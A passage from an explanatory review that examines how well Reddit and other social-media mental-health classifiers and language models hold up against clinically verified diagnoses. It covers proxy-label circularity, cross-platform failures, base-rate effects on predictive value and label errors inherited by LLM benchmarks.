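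Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting may explain the result, because Facebook is very public and people who face racism have good reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversations. De Freitas adds that newer language models, trained on much more varied text, might pick up signs that the older ones missed. If the setting does explain the result, Reddit's pseudonyms could make a difference, but testing this would require Reddit users to volunteer their race and fill in a questionnaire.

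### Other countries and languages

In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested depression models on Twitter users in seven countries who wrote mainly in English. They searched for phrases such as "I am depressed", and human raters confirmed 267 disclosures among the 1,556 users they reviewed. The team then trained two kinds of model on two existing Twitter datasets. The best combination found 90% of the depressed users from the United States, Britain and Australia, but only 48% of those from India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa. The other three combinations found 45% to 76% of the first group and 17% of the second. No model found more than five of the 15 depressed Nigerians.

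The best model's F1 for the three richer countries was 0.68, and a program that flagged everyone would have scored about 0.67. With roughly equal numbers of depressed and control users, this means the model also flagged about three-quarters of the control users in those countries, compared with about a quarter in the other four. Part of the gap in recall therefore comes from the model flagging Western users more readily, whether or not they were depressed. Ali and colleagues also found that some users mixed English with other languages and that common words differed between countries. "God" was prominent in Nigeria and India, and "work" in the richer countries.

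Large language models have made languages other than English easier to handle. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on eight datasets about depression or suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. None of the datasets came from Reddit. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.95, while one small open model scored as low as 0.21. Newer models would probably do better. But experts had labelled only four of the eight datasets, so a high score may mean only that a model reproduces doubtful labels.

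Raihan and colleagues also machine-translated each dataset into English and back, to test translation as a way to expand scarce data. They conclude that how much this hurts performance depends on the language. But GPT-4o's scores with step-by-step prompts fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets, an oddly uniform drop that doesn't fit that conclusion.

Models can also apply different standards in different languages. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 equivalent material in English and Chinese. Both models scored higher on stigma questionnaires when the prompts were in Chinese, and the language also affected how they classified text. When Jin and colleagues compared their Weibo data with a Twitter dataset covering several disorders, the two platforms often differed more from each other than the disorders did.

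### Reaching people whom clinics miss

Clinical data also leave people out, since a hospital sample contains only people who could get to a hospital and were willing to go. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most public mental-health datasets come either from English-language social media or from patients in North America and Europe. Puspo and colleagues found that datasets from outside social media are also mostly in English and mostly about depression.

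According to *Reddit as a “Safe Space”*, stigma keeps many people away from care, and some of them write online instead. *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors in Chinese Depression Posts?* describes a similar problem in China, where most people with depression avoid clinics and often go to hospital only for physical symptoms. The bipolar users on Reddit were younger than the participants in most trials, so their posts may show how the illness affects people whom trials tend not to recruit.

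Reddit has the advantage of including people who are ill but undiagnosed. Self-report datasets mostly lose this advantage because they accept only people who claim a diagnosis. Forum-based labels include undiagnosed people but mix them with visitors who aren't ill. Jagfeld and colleagues suggest that Reddit would be better used to recruit people for clinical studies, where a clinician could examine them.

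### Is the author a person?

Some accounts are automated, and one person can have several accounts. Jagfeld and colleagues removed 30 automated accounts by hand, but they checked only accounts with very many posts or with "bot" or "auto" in the name, so they would have missed a bot that posted less and had an ordinary name.

Chatbots have made it harder to verify who writes the posts, because anyone can now produce a believable post about depression in seconds. There appears to be no published estimate of how much of the text in Reddit's mental-health forums is machine-written. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) examines 51 of the site's most popular communities, grouped by broad function, from 2022 to 2024. Some are for social support, but the selection isn't designed to represent forums for particular illnesses.

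*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two automatic detectors of machine-written text on 223,775 comments from 149 communities. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, machine-written comments did not accumulate faster in communities where people seek information than in the comparison communities, and by one estimate they fell by 5.7% relative to them. This is reassuring about the information-seeking communities, but a relative measure can't show how common machine-written text is, because the difference would be zero even if such text had doubled everywhere.

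Machine-written text could damage a dataset in two ways. A post that a chatbot invented for r/depression gets the label "depressed" although it describes nobody's experience. If someone who is ill asks a chatbot to tidy up their post, the label is correct but the wording is no longer their own. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) compared three language models' answers to questions from 55 Reddit mental-health communities with people's replies, and found the models' answers more generic and less tied to the person's circumstances. If chatbots edit posts in the same way, they will remove details that a clinician would want to read.

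The posts in RSDD and SMHD were written before ChatGPT's release, so they don't have this problem, but *MindSET* includes nearly two years of later posts. Researchers who want to be sure that people wrote the text may therefore have to rely on older posts, even though the language in them is going out of date.

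## Do the models work on people with a verified diagnosis?

The direct test is to train a model on proxy labels and then run it on people whom clinicians have examined, but researchers have rarely done this. In the best-known attempt, Ernala and colleagues (2019) compared models trained on three kinds of proxy label for schizophrenia. All three performed well on their own data, and none did meaningfully better than guessing on real patients. The study is small and has a serious design flaw, but larger replications are hard to find.

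### Four models for schizophrenia

The three proxy models were trained on data from Twitter users. The affiliation model's ill group was the 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation. The self-report model used 412 people who had tweeted that they had schizophrenia, and the appraised model used the 153 people whose tweets about a diagnosis two clinicians had found convincing. The controls were random Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia and resembled the ill group in language, number of posts, followers and accounts followed.

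The team trained a fourth model, the patient model, on data that included people with a verified diagnosis. It recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments and confirmed with the SCID interview and other clinical tools that they had schizophrenia or a similar psychotic disorder. It also recruited 55 healthy people who had passed a psychiatric screening. All 143 shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team set aside 20 patients and nine healthy people for a final test and trained the patient model on the other 114.

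All four models were simple classifiers that used the same kinds of information: the 500 most common words and short phrases, plus scores for categories of language such as anger. Each was tested by cross-validation and on the 29 people set aside. In cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. The numbers of people flagged were calculated from the published error rates.

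| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) | F1 on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 | 0.61 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 | 0.70 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Flagging everyone | – | 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 0.82 |

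Cross-validation was a very poor guide to how well the models worked on patients. A hospital that chose the model with the best cross-validation score would have picked the affiliation model, which did by far the worst on the patients. The patient model did best on them, despite having the lowest cross-validation score.

A model that had learned nothing would get an AUC of about 0.5. The affiliation model's AUC of 0.20 means it gave the healthy person a higher score than the patient in about four of every five possible pairs. It had therefore learned something that separates the two groups, but it scored them in the wrong direction.

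### What the proxy models had learned

"Mental health", "illness", "help", "suicide" and "stigma" were among the terms that most raised the affiliation model's score, while "I'm" lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect a model to learn from followers of a support organisation, many of whom talk about illness a great deal and probably say less about themselves.

The patients seldom wrote like that. One swore constantly, and the affiliation model treated swearing as a sign of health. It also flagged a healthy participant who had written about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes and had said, apparently as a joke, that they used their phone in day mode because they were mentally ill.

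The appraised model made subtler mistakes. It was trained on posts by people whose self-reports clinicians believed, and its influential words included "die", "alone", "cry" and "sorry". Healthy people use such words too, and the model flagged one healthy participant who often wrote "creepy", "hell" and "jesus" in casual conversation or about pop culture. It also missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

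Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy models recognise people who are opening up about schizophrenia or looking for support on Twitter. Their patients did neither on social media. Psychologists would call this a failure of construct validity, because the label doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. The patient who wrote about travel raises a harder problem, because better labels will not help a model detect an illness if it leaves no trace in what someone posts.

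### Twenty patients and nine healthy people

The F1 scores are nearly useless here because more than two-thirds of the people in the test were patients. A program that flagged everyone would have had an F1 of 0.82, higher than any of the four models. AUC is the better measure because a program can't raise it by flagging everyone.

But with only nine healthy people, AUC is very imprecise. A standard margin-of-error formula gives ranges of about 0.28 to 0.74 for the appraised model, 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model, and almost zero to about 0.39 for the affiliation model. The affiliation model's failure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the self-report and appraised models could easily be. The study is weak evidence that having clinicians read the tweets helps.

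The serious flaw in Ernala and colleagues' study is that all three proxy models were trained on tweets, but 99% of the posts from the patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. Most of the patients also had private accounts, whereas the Twitter users' accounts were largely public, and people write differently for friends and relatives than for strangers. Changing platforms can by itself greatly reduce a model's performance. Pall and Yadav's stress classifiers, for example, were barely better than guessing on tweets (AUC 0.52 to 0.54). The move to Facebook must explain some of the large drop in performance in Ernala and colleagues' study, but how much is unknown.

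The team did check for differences between the platforms. It compared participants' Facebook and Twitter language using a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and treated the platforms as equivalent after getting 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. But when it used a similar score to compare the affiliation group's language with the patients', it treated a result of 0.907 as a sign that the two groups differed. It is hard to see why 0.907 would indicate a difference when 0.84 did not.

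The team could have avoided this problem by testing the three proxy models on Twitter data, which they were trained on. Fifteen patients and 23 healthy people had shared their Twitter archives. The team reasonably thought 38 people were too few to build a reliable model, but the proxy models didn't need patients for training. All 38 could have been used for testing, which is more than the 29 people the team did use.

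Differences in platform use may also have raised the patient model's score. Of the 88 patients, 73 (83%) gave Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy people (58%). A program that flagged every Facebook user without reading their posts would have an AUC of about 0.62 on the whole group. The patient model also had the advantage of being tested on people recruited in the same way as those it had trained on, so its score of 0.82 is weak evidence of how well it would do at another hospital.

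The study shows that a model can score well in cross-validation on proxy labels and still fail completely on patients. It doesn't show how much of the failure came from the labels. It also used no Reddit data. Patients may well make up a larger share of people who post in r/schizophrenia than of people who follow a charity, in which case an affiliation label from Reddit would be better than the one used in this study. Nobody has run the same test with Reddit labels.

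### Better labels, lower scores

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, avoided the platform problem by staying on Twitter. They recruited 1,006 users, gave them questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and, with their consent, linked the answers to a year of Twitter activity. A questionnaire is weaker evidence than an interview, but everyone answers the same questions, including people who would never tweet about their mental health.

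A model trained to predict depression scores from the tweets of 70% of the participants, and tested on the rest, explained 2.5% of the variance in scores. Its typical error was about 1% smaller than the error from guessing the average score for everyone. Age and gender alone explained 3.9% of the variance, and adding the tweets raised this only to 4.5%.

The model wasn't specific to depression either. It predicted social anxiety just as well (2.5%), and generalised anxiety (4.1%) and schizotypy (3.5%), a set of traits that resemble mild psychosis, better. It seems to have picked up a faint sign of general distress. A clinic couldn't use a depression classifier like this to decide which treatment someone needs.

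Kelley and colleagues then used the same people and tweets and changed only the label. When "depressed" meant scoring above the questionnaire's cutoff, a classifier had an AUC of about 0.57. When it meant using depression-related keywords in tweets, the AUC was 0.83. Only half of the people who used those keywords met the cutoff for depression. This is a very clear example of the circularity described earlier.

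The study had only 231 tweets from the average participant, and it counted words in fixed categories, which is crude by today's standards. For the quarter of participants with the most tweets, the variance explained rose to 4.3%. A modern language model would probably find more signal in the text. But Kelley and colleagues' simulations suggest that their method would have detected a much stronger signal if the word categories had contained one. They also note that weak predictors are normal in psychiatry, where even childhood adversity predicts mental health problems at 18 with an AUC of only 0.58.

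Labels can also come from medical records, as in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018). The team approached 11,224 patients in one American emergency department over 26 months. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their social media and medical records, of whom 1,175 managed to log in to Facebook. The final sample was 683 people, 114 of whom had a diagnosis code for depression. For each of the 114, the team used only posts from before the first depression code. They also chose five patients without a code for each and used their posts from the same period.

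The model's AUC was 0.69. Using only posts from the six months before the diagnosis code, it was 0.72, but for a smaller group of 307 people who posted regularly. About three months before the diagnosis, it was 0.62. This pattern is encouraging because a model that detects the early signs of an illness should do better as the diagnosis approaches.

Eichstaedt and colleagues say that this roughly matches the accuracy of depression questionnaires, but the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. They calculated the questionnaires' accuracy from the published tables of a study of elderly Americans. That study judged billing codes against questionnaires, whereas Eichstaedt and colleagues judged the questionnaires against the codes. A questionnaire that correctly detects a depression no doctor has recorded is therefore counted as wrong. The codes are also an imprecise standard, as the team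 admits, because a code may mean only that a patient mentioned having been depressed in the past. The team also left out of the control group 36 people who took antidepressants without a depression code and 40 with related diagnoses such as bipolar disorder. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the model's task easier than it would be in screening, where such people would be included.

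Eichstaedt and colleagues found that people who later received a diagnosis code for depression used "I" and "me" more than others, and about 70% of their participants were Black. Rai and colleagues later found that link only among White participants. The results may differ because the two studies defined depression differently.

*Interaction of artificial intelligence, mental disorders, and diverse data modalities* summarises a 2020 study by Birnbaum's group of Facebook messages and images from 223 people, some with schizophrenia-type or mood disorders and some healthy. The models told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77, using activity from more than a year before the first hospital stay.

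| Study | Platform | How researchers decided who was ill | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernala and colleagues, patient model | Mostly Facebook | Clinical interview | 143 | 0.76 in cross-validation, 0.82 on 29 people |
| Birnbaum's group (2020) | Facebook | Recruited patients and healthy volunteers | 223 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Eichstaedt and colleagues | Facebook | Codes in medical records | 683 | 0.69 |
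| Kelley and colleagues | Twitter | Questionnaire | 1,006 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Kelley and colleagues | Twitter | Keywords in tweets | 1,006 | 0.83 |

Social media text seems to carry some information about mental illness, but much less than the usual benchmark scores suggest. The rows in the table differ in illness, platform and method, so they can't be used to rank the labels. Telling a patient with schizophrenia from someone screened for good health, for example, is probably easier than spotting depression among ordinary Twitter users. Only the two rows from Kelley and colleagues isolate the effect of the label, which changed AUC by about a quarter of a point.

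### How rarely anyone checks

These studies are several years old, and their methods predate the models people use now. For the most part, nobody has repeated them with better models and more patients.

Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models (mostly BERT and its relatives) to detect mental health conditions in text. Two-thirds (133) used social media or online forums, and 72 used Reddit. Trained clinicians supplied the labels in 17 papers. None of the 201 papers described rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and the reviewers know of no system among them that any health service uses in routine care. Papers with no medically affiliated author were significantly more likely to rely on social media.

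Another review, *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* (Hasan, Shifat and colleagues, 2026), covered 35 studies, 14 of them based on social media. It found, without giving a count, that "very few" tested their models on data from another source or a later period. *A review of the application of digital phenotyping* covers a narrower field, attempts to predict depression around childbirth from people's digital traces. It found that one of seven studies tested its model on people or data from a source not used to build it (external validation).

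External validation may still use Reddit data without verified diagnoses. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* reports an external test of its depression model, but the test data also came from Reddit and had the same kind of forum-based label. The paper lists patients with clinician-validated diagnoses among the groups on which nobody has tested the model. *Sentiment trajectory modeling in mental health discussions via transformer-based analysis* uses SMHD, a collection of Reddit users who say they have a diagnosis, as its external dataset. The models did about as well there as on their original data, which the paper takes as evidence that they generalise to unseen real-world discussions. Perhaps they do generalise to other Reddit discussions, but this doesn't show that they work on people with a verified diagnosis. The affiliation model for schizophrenia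 would probably also have done well on a second group of charity followers, without that showing it could detect schizophrenia.

*Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* acknowledges in its limitations section that its system identifies talk about mental health, that detecting psychiatric disorders is a very different task, and that none of the paper's scores measures how much the two tasks differ.

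### Newer tests on clinical interviews

Since 2025, several teams have tested models on interview transcripts, which are at least closer to the clinic than posts are. In one of these studies, *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a classifier on 286,994 Reddit posts, half from forums such as r/Anxiety and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit. The classifier used 13 simple features, including positive and negative wording, post length and the use of "I" and "me", and reached an AUC of 0.95 on held-out posts. Utsa also reports external validation on 35 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, an American collection in which people talk to an animated interviewer that a hidden person controls.

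But the classifier made no predictions about those 35 people. Utsa compared 17 who had high scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts) with 18 who did not, and checked whether each feature differed in the same direction as on Reddit. Nine of 12 did. If the features were independent and equally likely to differ in either direction, at least nine would match about 7% of the time. They aren't independent, because several measure positive and negative wording in slightly different ways. The paper describes the interviewees as clinically diagnosed with anxiety disorders, although the PHQ-8 is a depression questionnaire, a mismatch it acknowledges among its limitations.

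The most important feature on Reddit was how often people wrote "I" or "me". In the interviews, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. On Reddit, a classifier that used only the two features for "I" and "me" still had an F1 of 0.87, which Utsa reads as evidence that anxious people focus on themselves. But posts on r/AskReddit are questions to strangers, which don't contain many "I"s, so the classifier may instead have been separating r/AskReddit posts from the others.

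Other models have done well on DAIC-WOZ. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a language model adapted to people's accounts of their own lives that identified interviewees who scored at least 5 on the depression questionnaire with an AUC of 0.92. That threshold is half the usual cutoff, so it includes people with mild symptoms. On a separate set of personal narratives, the model beat GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, by only 0.034 to 0.046. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used a language model to extract features linked to depression from 186 of the interviews, then predicted each person's PHQ-8 score with an average error of 2.91 points on a 0-to-24 scale.

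These are good results, but in DAIC-WOZ the word "clinical" describes the conversation and not the label. The label is still a questionnaire score.

A few studies use ratings by trained interviewers. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* describes a German model that learned from structured clinical interviews, along with some synthetic ones, to rate depressive symptoms from 0 to 6. Its average error was 0.7 to 1.0 points per symptom. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, researchers tested 11 open models on 678 partial interview transcripts from 373 people. The best, Llama 3.3, was right about 80% of the time, but about 78% of the participants were at high risk, so a program that flagged everyone would have been right almost as often. Llama 3.3 flagged 93% of the people at risk and 42% of those who weren't, mostly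 because it treated ordinary experiences as symptoms.

In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 items for each. The best two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched an expert panel on 72% of items, outperforming about 64% of the 108 early-career clinicians who did the same task from video. With only three interviews, all acted, the study is little more than a demonstration, but it suggests that current models can assess a psychiatric conversation about as well as an early-career clinician.

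None of this supports the Reddit labels, because the models in these interview studies did not learn to identify depression from forum membership or a search for "I was diagnosed". The interview transcripts were also much more informative, because they contain answers to questions that the invented r/depression post leaves open.

Models trained on clinical interviews can also generalise poorly. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested 96 versions of a depression model on the extended version of DAIC-WOZ. The version that came first in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the winner of the official test had come 41st in cross-validation. When they repeatedly resampled the people in the test, the winner stayed first only about a third of the time. Models that were almost perfect on a Chinese or an Italian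 collection of interviews did much worse on others. Leaderboards on small clinical datasets can therefore mislead much as those on large Reddit datasets can.

It is still hard to find a study that takes a classifier trained on Reddit labels, tests it on people whom a clinician has examined, and reports the AUC. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, says that Reddit-trained models often do worse on Twitter or clinical data, but only in a single sentence about an unresolved problem.

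### What a good score means when few people are ill

Suppose that somebody does run that test and the model does well, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of well people it clears). Its positive predictive value (PPV) would still depend on how common the illness is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of people who are ill. The table applies this to 1,000 people.

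| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Well people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The model is the same in every row. Many Reddit datasets have equal numbers of ill and control posts, so their published precision corresponds to the top row. A platform or health service that screened everybody would get a precision closer to those in the bottom two rows.

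Utsa's classifier had a precision of 93% on a test set that was about half anxiety posts, and the paper concludes that this minimises false alarms and makes the approach suitable for large-scale screening. The classifier flagged 86% of the anxiety posts and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. If only 5% of posts came from people with anxiety, precision would fall to about 42%, so most of the alarms would be false. False alarms are more likely still when screening people rather than single posts, because a person usually has more than one post. The errors surely aren't entirely independent, but if they were, a well person with ten posts would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm.

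The same arithmetic applies to models that learned from patients. In a test where 69% of people had a psychotic disorder, 93% of those flagged by Ernala and colleagues' patient model had one. If only 1% of people had one, the same error rates would mean that about 6% of those flagged did. Llama's error rates on the psychosis-risk interviews would give about 10% if one person in 20 were at risk.

If 5% of people are ill, a model with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% to have a positive predictive value of 90%. No study in this section comes close to that specificity.

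Screening can still be useful despite this, and it would be unfair to hold software to a standard that questionnaires don't meet. With the pooled analysis's sensitivity and specificity of 85% each, the PHQ-9 has a positive predictive value of only 23% when 5% of people are depressed. Doctors can accept that because a high score leads to a conversation that sorts out the false alarms. However, the PHQ-9's 85% figures come from comparing it with interviews, whereas a score on a Reddit benchmark comes from comparing a model with proxy labels.

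## Do large language models and chatbots inherit the problem?

Large language models and chatbots can inherit the problem, depending on how they use Reddit text. A model that is only pretrained on forum posts can't learn wrong labels because it isn't given any. A model fine-tuned on the older datasets learns their labels, including the wrong ones. A general model such as GPT-4 may have been trained on many Reddit posts without those labels, but researchers often evaluate it against them, which can make it look worse than it is. Chatbot developers also use the replies to posts, which the classifiers mostly didn't use.

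### Pretraining on the forums

In *MentalBERT*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two general models, BERT and RoBERTa, for about eight more days on 13.7 million sentences from seven subreddits. Six of these, including r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, are about mental health, and the seventh is r/offmychest, a forum for confessions.

Training on Reddit mental-health posts adapts a model to the way people write in those forums, so any skew in who posts there carries over. Ji and colleagues, who trained MentalRoBERTa this way, acknowledge possible bias and leave measuring it to later work. After fine-tuning on eight labelled datasets, MentalRoBERTa had a higher F1 than ordinary RoBERTa on six, but the average gain across all eight was only 0.6 points out of 100. It did slightly worse on the University of Maryland suicide-risk data (58.6 against 60.3).

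Label noise enters during fine-tuning, so a classifier built on MentalBERT is only as trustworthy as the labels its developers choose. Ji and colleagues state that the models' predictions are not psychiatric diagnoses.

### How a doubtful label becomes a written explanation

Classifiers like these output a category without giving reasons. In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) set out to build a model that also gives reasons. They turned ten older datasets into 105,000 questions and answers and fine-tuned Llama 2, a general model from Meta, on them. They report that three of the ten datasets have weakly supervised labels, meaning that a rule assigned the labels and nobody judged each post. Those three datasets supply about 58% of the examples.

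For each post, the team gave ChatGPT the text, the dataset's existing label and a few sample explanations written by experts, and ChatGPT wrote an explanation for the label. A program then put the result into a standard question-and-answer form, such as "Does the poster suffer from depression?" answered by "Yes" and the reasoning. The team trained Llama 2 on these pairs until it produced similar answers.

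Suppose a man posts about his wife, who won't get out of bed, and the dataset labels the post "depression" because of the forum he chose. ChatGPT can easily write a convincing explanation for that label, citing the post's mentions of exhaustion, hopelessness and a loss of pleasure in family life. If a new dataset includes this explanation, readers will find the wrong label much harder to doubt because it now comes with a paragraph of evidence.

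ChatGPT sometimes disagreed with the datasets' labels. For example, it replied that the label PTSD was wrong for a tweet about when to take a pregnancy test. The team had experts check such cases and rewrite the answers. ChatGPT agreed with more than 90% of the labels on seven of the ten datasets, but with fewer than 70% on T-SID, the Twitter dataset that included the pregnancy-test tweet.

Yang and colleagues treat ChatGPT's agreement with the labels as a sign that the labels are correct. This is a weak check, because the prompt had already told ChatGPT the label. When the prompt left out the label but kept the sample explanations, ChatGPT's F1 was only 60 on SWMH, one of the seven collections, which contains 54,412 Reddit posts. Percentage agreement and F1 are different measures, but a gap that wide suggests that ChatGPT was often repeating the label it was given.

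In MentaLLaMA, the labels for SWMH posts are suicide, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression and "None". Sekaran and colleagues used exactly the same number of posts, but their labels are subreddit names, including Off My Chest. The "None" posts are therefore almost certainly confessions from r/offmychest, and the people who wrote them may well be depressed. Ji and colleagues had counted the same forum as mental-health text.

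The team also had three doctoral students in quantitative psychology score 200 of ChatGPT's explanations, and most of the explanations got high marks for consistency. But consistency here means that the explanation supports the label, so a good argument for a wrong label can get full marks. The students also rated reliability, which depends on the facts in the post, and most explanations scored at least 2 out of 3.

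The descriptions of the data also contain errors. Both papers list a 2015 collection of tweets as Reddit data. Yang and colleagues attribute T-SID's poor labels to a method that grouped subreddits, although T-SID consists of tweets.

### When a better model scores lower

MentalRoBERTa has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and GPT-4 is thousands of times larger. But in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 had a lower F1 than MentalRoBERTa on all eight datasets with scores for both. It trailed by 4 to 13 points on seven, and on T-SID it scored 40 to MentalRoBERTa's 89.

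GPT-4 may have been worse at some of these tasks. But MentalRoBERTa had also trained on examples from each dataset, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, so it could learn the habits of whoever or whatever had labelled them. A model that copies wrong labels can outscore one that is always right. If only 70% of a test's labels are right, a model that scores 89% must have matched at least 19 wrong labels in every 100, because only 70 are right.

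Nobody knows the real share of correct labels in T-SID. It would be under 70% if all of ChatGPT's objections were correct, but ChatGPT made mistakes too. In the loneliness dataset, it labeled someone lonely who was sulking because no ramen shop was open on New Year's Day. So we can't tell how much of the 49-point gap comes from GPT-4's errors.

In the same study, the largest MentaLLaMA model scored 71 on T-SID even when the team left that dataset out of training, against 33 for ChatGPT without sample explanations. The model may have learned the labelling habits of the researchers who built T-SID, because they also built SWMH, which was still in the training data. Yang and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that their model generalises well.

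Benchmarks outside mental health also inherit faulty labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces how labels pass unchanged from old benchmarks into new ones, along with their errors. It uses the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% turned out to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also treats a model's agreement with flagged labels as a possible sign that the model has seen the test or that its developers have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

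Researchers still test new models by comparing their output with annotators' labels. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, prompted Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to find eight emotions linked to depression in about 6,000 labelled Reddit posts. Gemma's F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for an older model fine-tuned on that dataset. The older model may recognise emotions better, or it may have learned the annotators' habits, and the scores are consistent with either. Gulino and Petrucci then ran Gemma on 469,692 Reddit comments and concluded that large-scale psychological monitoring is feasible. Verified diagnoses for even a few hundred of the commenters would have been much better evidence.

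Higher scores can also mislead. *MindSET* reports F1 scores up to 18 points above earlier results on SMHD, but the earlier results were measured on SMHD's test posts and the new ones on MindSET's, so the new test may just be easier. MindSET's control posts average 51 words and those of its diagnosed groups 75 to 79, so any classifier could use length, which has nothing to do with illness, to help tell the groups apart. A method based on word counts also beat BERT on all seven conditions, by 8 to 12 points.

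### When psychologists write the labels

The solution is better labels. Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Still Not Quite There!*, built a dataset called ANGST to test whether models can recognise depression, anxiety, both or neither in a Reddit post. They gathered posts from 8,083 people who had disclosed depression, anxiety or a related disorder, dropped the short posts, kept those with the most emotional vocabulary and drew 3,000 at random. Two psychologists labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. After the team removed posts that might identify someone, 2,876 were left.

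Everyone whose posts are in ANGST had disclosed a disorder, so a post labeled "neither" may still come from someone who is unwell. That makes the groups hard to tell apart, even for the psychologists, whose agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.62 for depression and only 0.42 for anxiety.

The table shows how some of the models did when they judged each condition separately.

| Model | Depression posts flagged | Other posts wrongly flagged as depression | Anxiety posts flagged | Other posts wrongly flagged as anxiety |
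|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT, fine-tuned | 98% | 68% | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 88% | 73% | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% | 75% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 57% | 83% | 24% |
| GPT-4 with labelled examples | 99% | 75% | 91% | 39% |

All the models found nearly every post that showed depression, but they also wrongly flagged more than half of the others. GPT-4's F1 score for depression was 0.78, while a program that flagged every post would have scored about 0.71. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both wrong about depression on 761 posts, and psychologists had found no depression in 719 of those. The models had particular trouble telling past from present depression.

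Adding labelled examples to the prompt made GPT-4 worse. Hengle and colleagues suspect that the examples added noise, partly because GPT-3.5 had written their labels. If so, GPT-3.5's mistakes affected GPT-4 through the prompt, without any training. Chhetri and colleagues found that Llama 3 also included too much when it labelled Bluesky posts for disclosures of distress, counting advocacy, metaphors and talk about other people.

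Models have improved since then. For *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and a clinical social worker labelled 600 Reddit test posts for seven kinds of crisis, including active suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, counting only the poster's own experiences. Although many of the posts came from forums such as r/SuicideWatch and r/selfharm, the clinicians found no crisis in 186 of the 600 (31%). Of the crises they found, 43% were in the past.

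GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since replaced by stronger models, assigned exactly the same labels as the clinicians to 82% of the posts. The best open model did so for 77% and the smallest Llama model for 50%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from ANGST, because a plan for suicide is easier to recognise in a post than a depressive disorder.

Byun and colleagues also tried to correct wrong labels in their test set. A psychologist reviewed 131 test posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human label, and could change the label. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody reviewed the posts where the models and the clinicians agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain. The corrections could also only raise GPT's and Claude's scores or leave them unchanged.

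*ReDSM5* has more detailed, sentence-by-sentence labels, but it reports results only for small models. The best classifier, a Llama with one billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.54 across the nine symptoms of depression. That score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### A diagnosis that nobody checked

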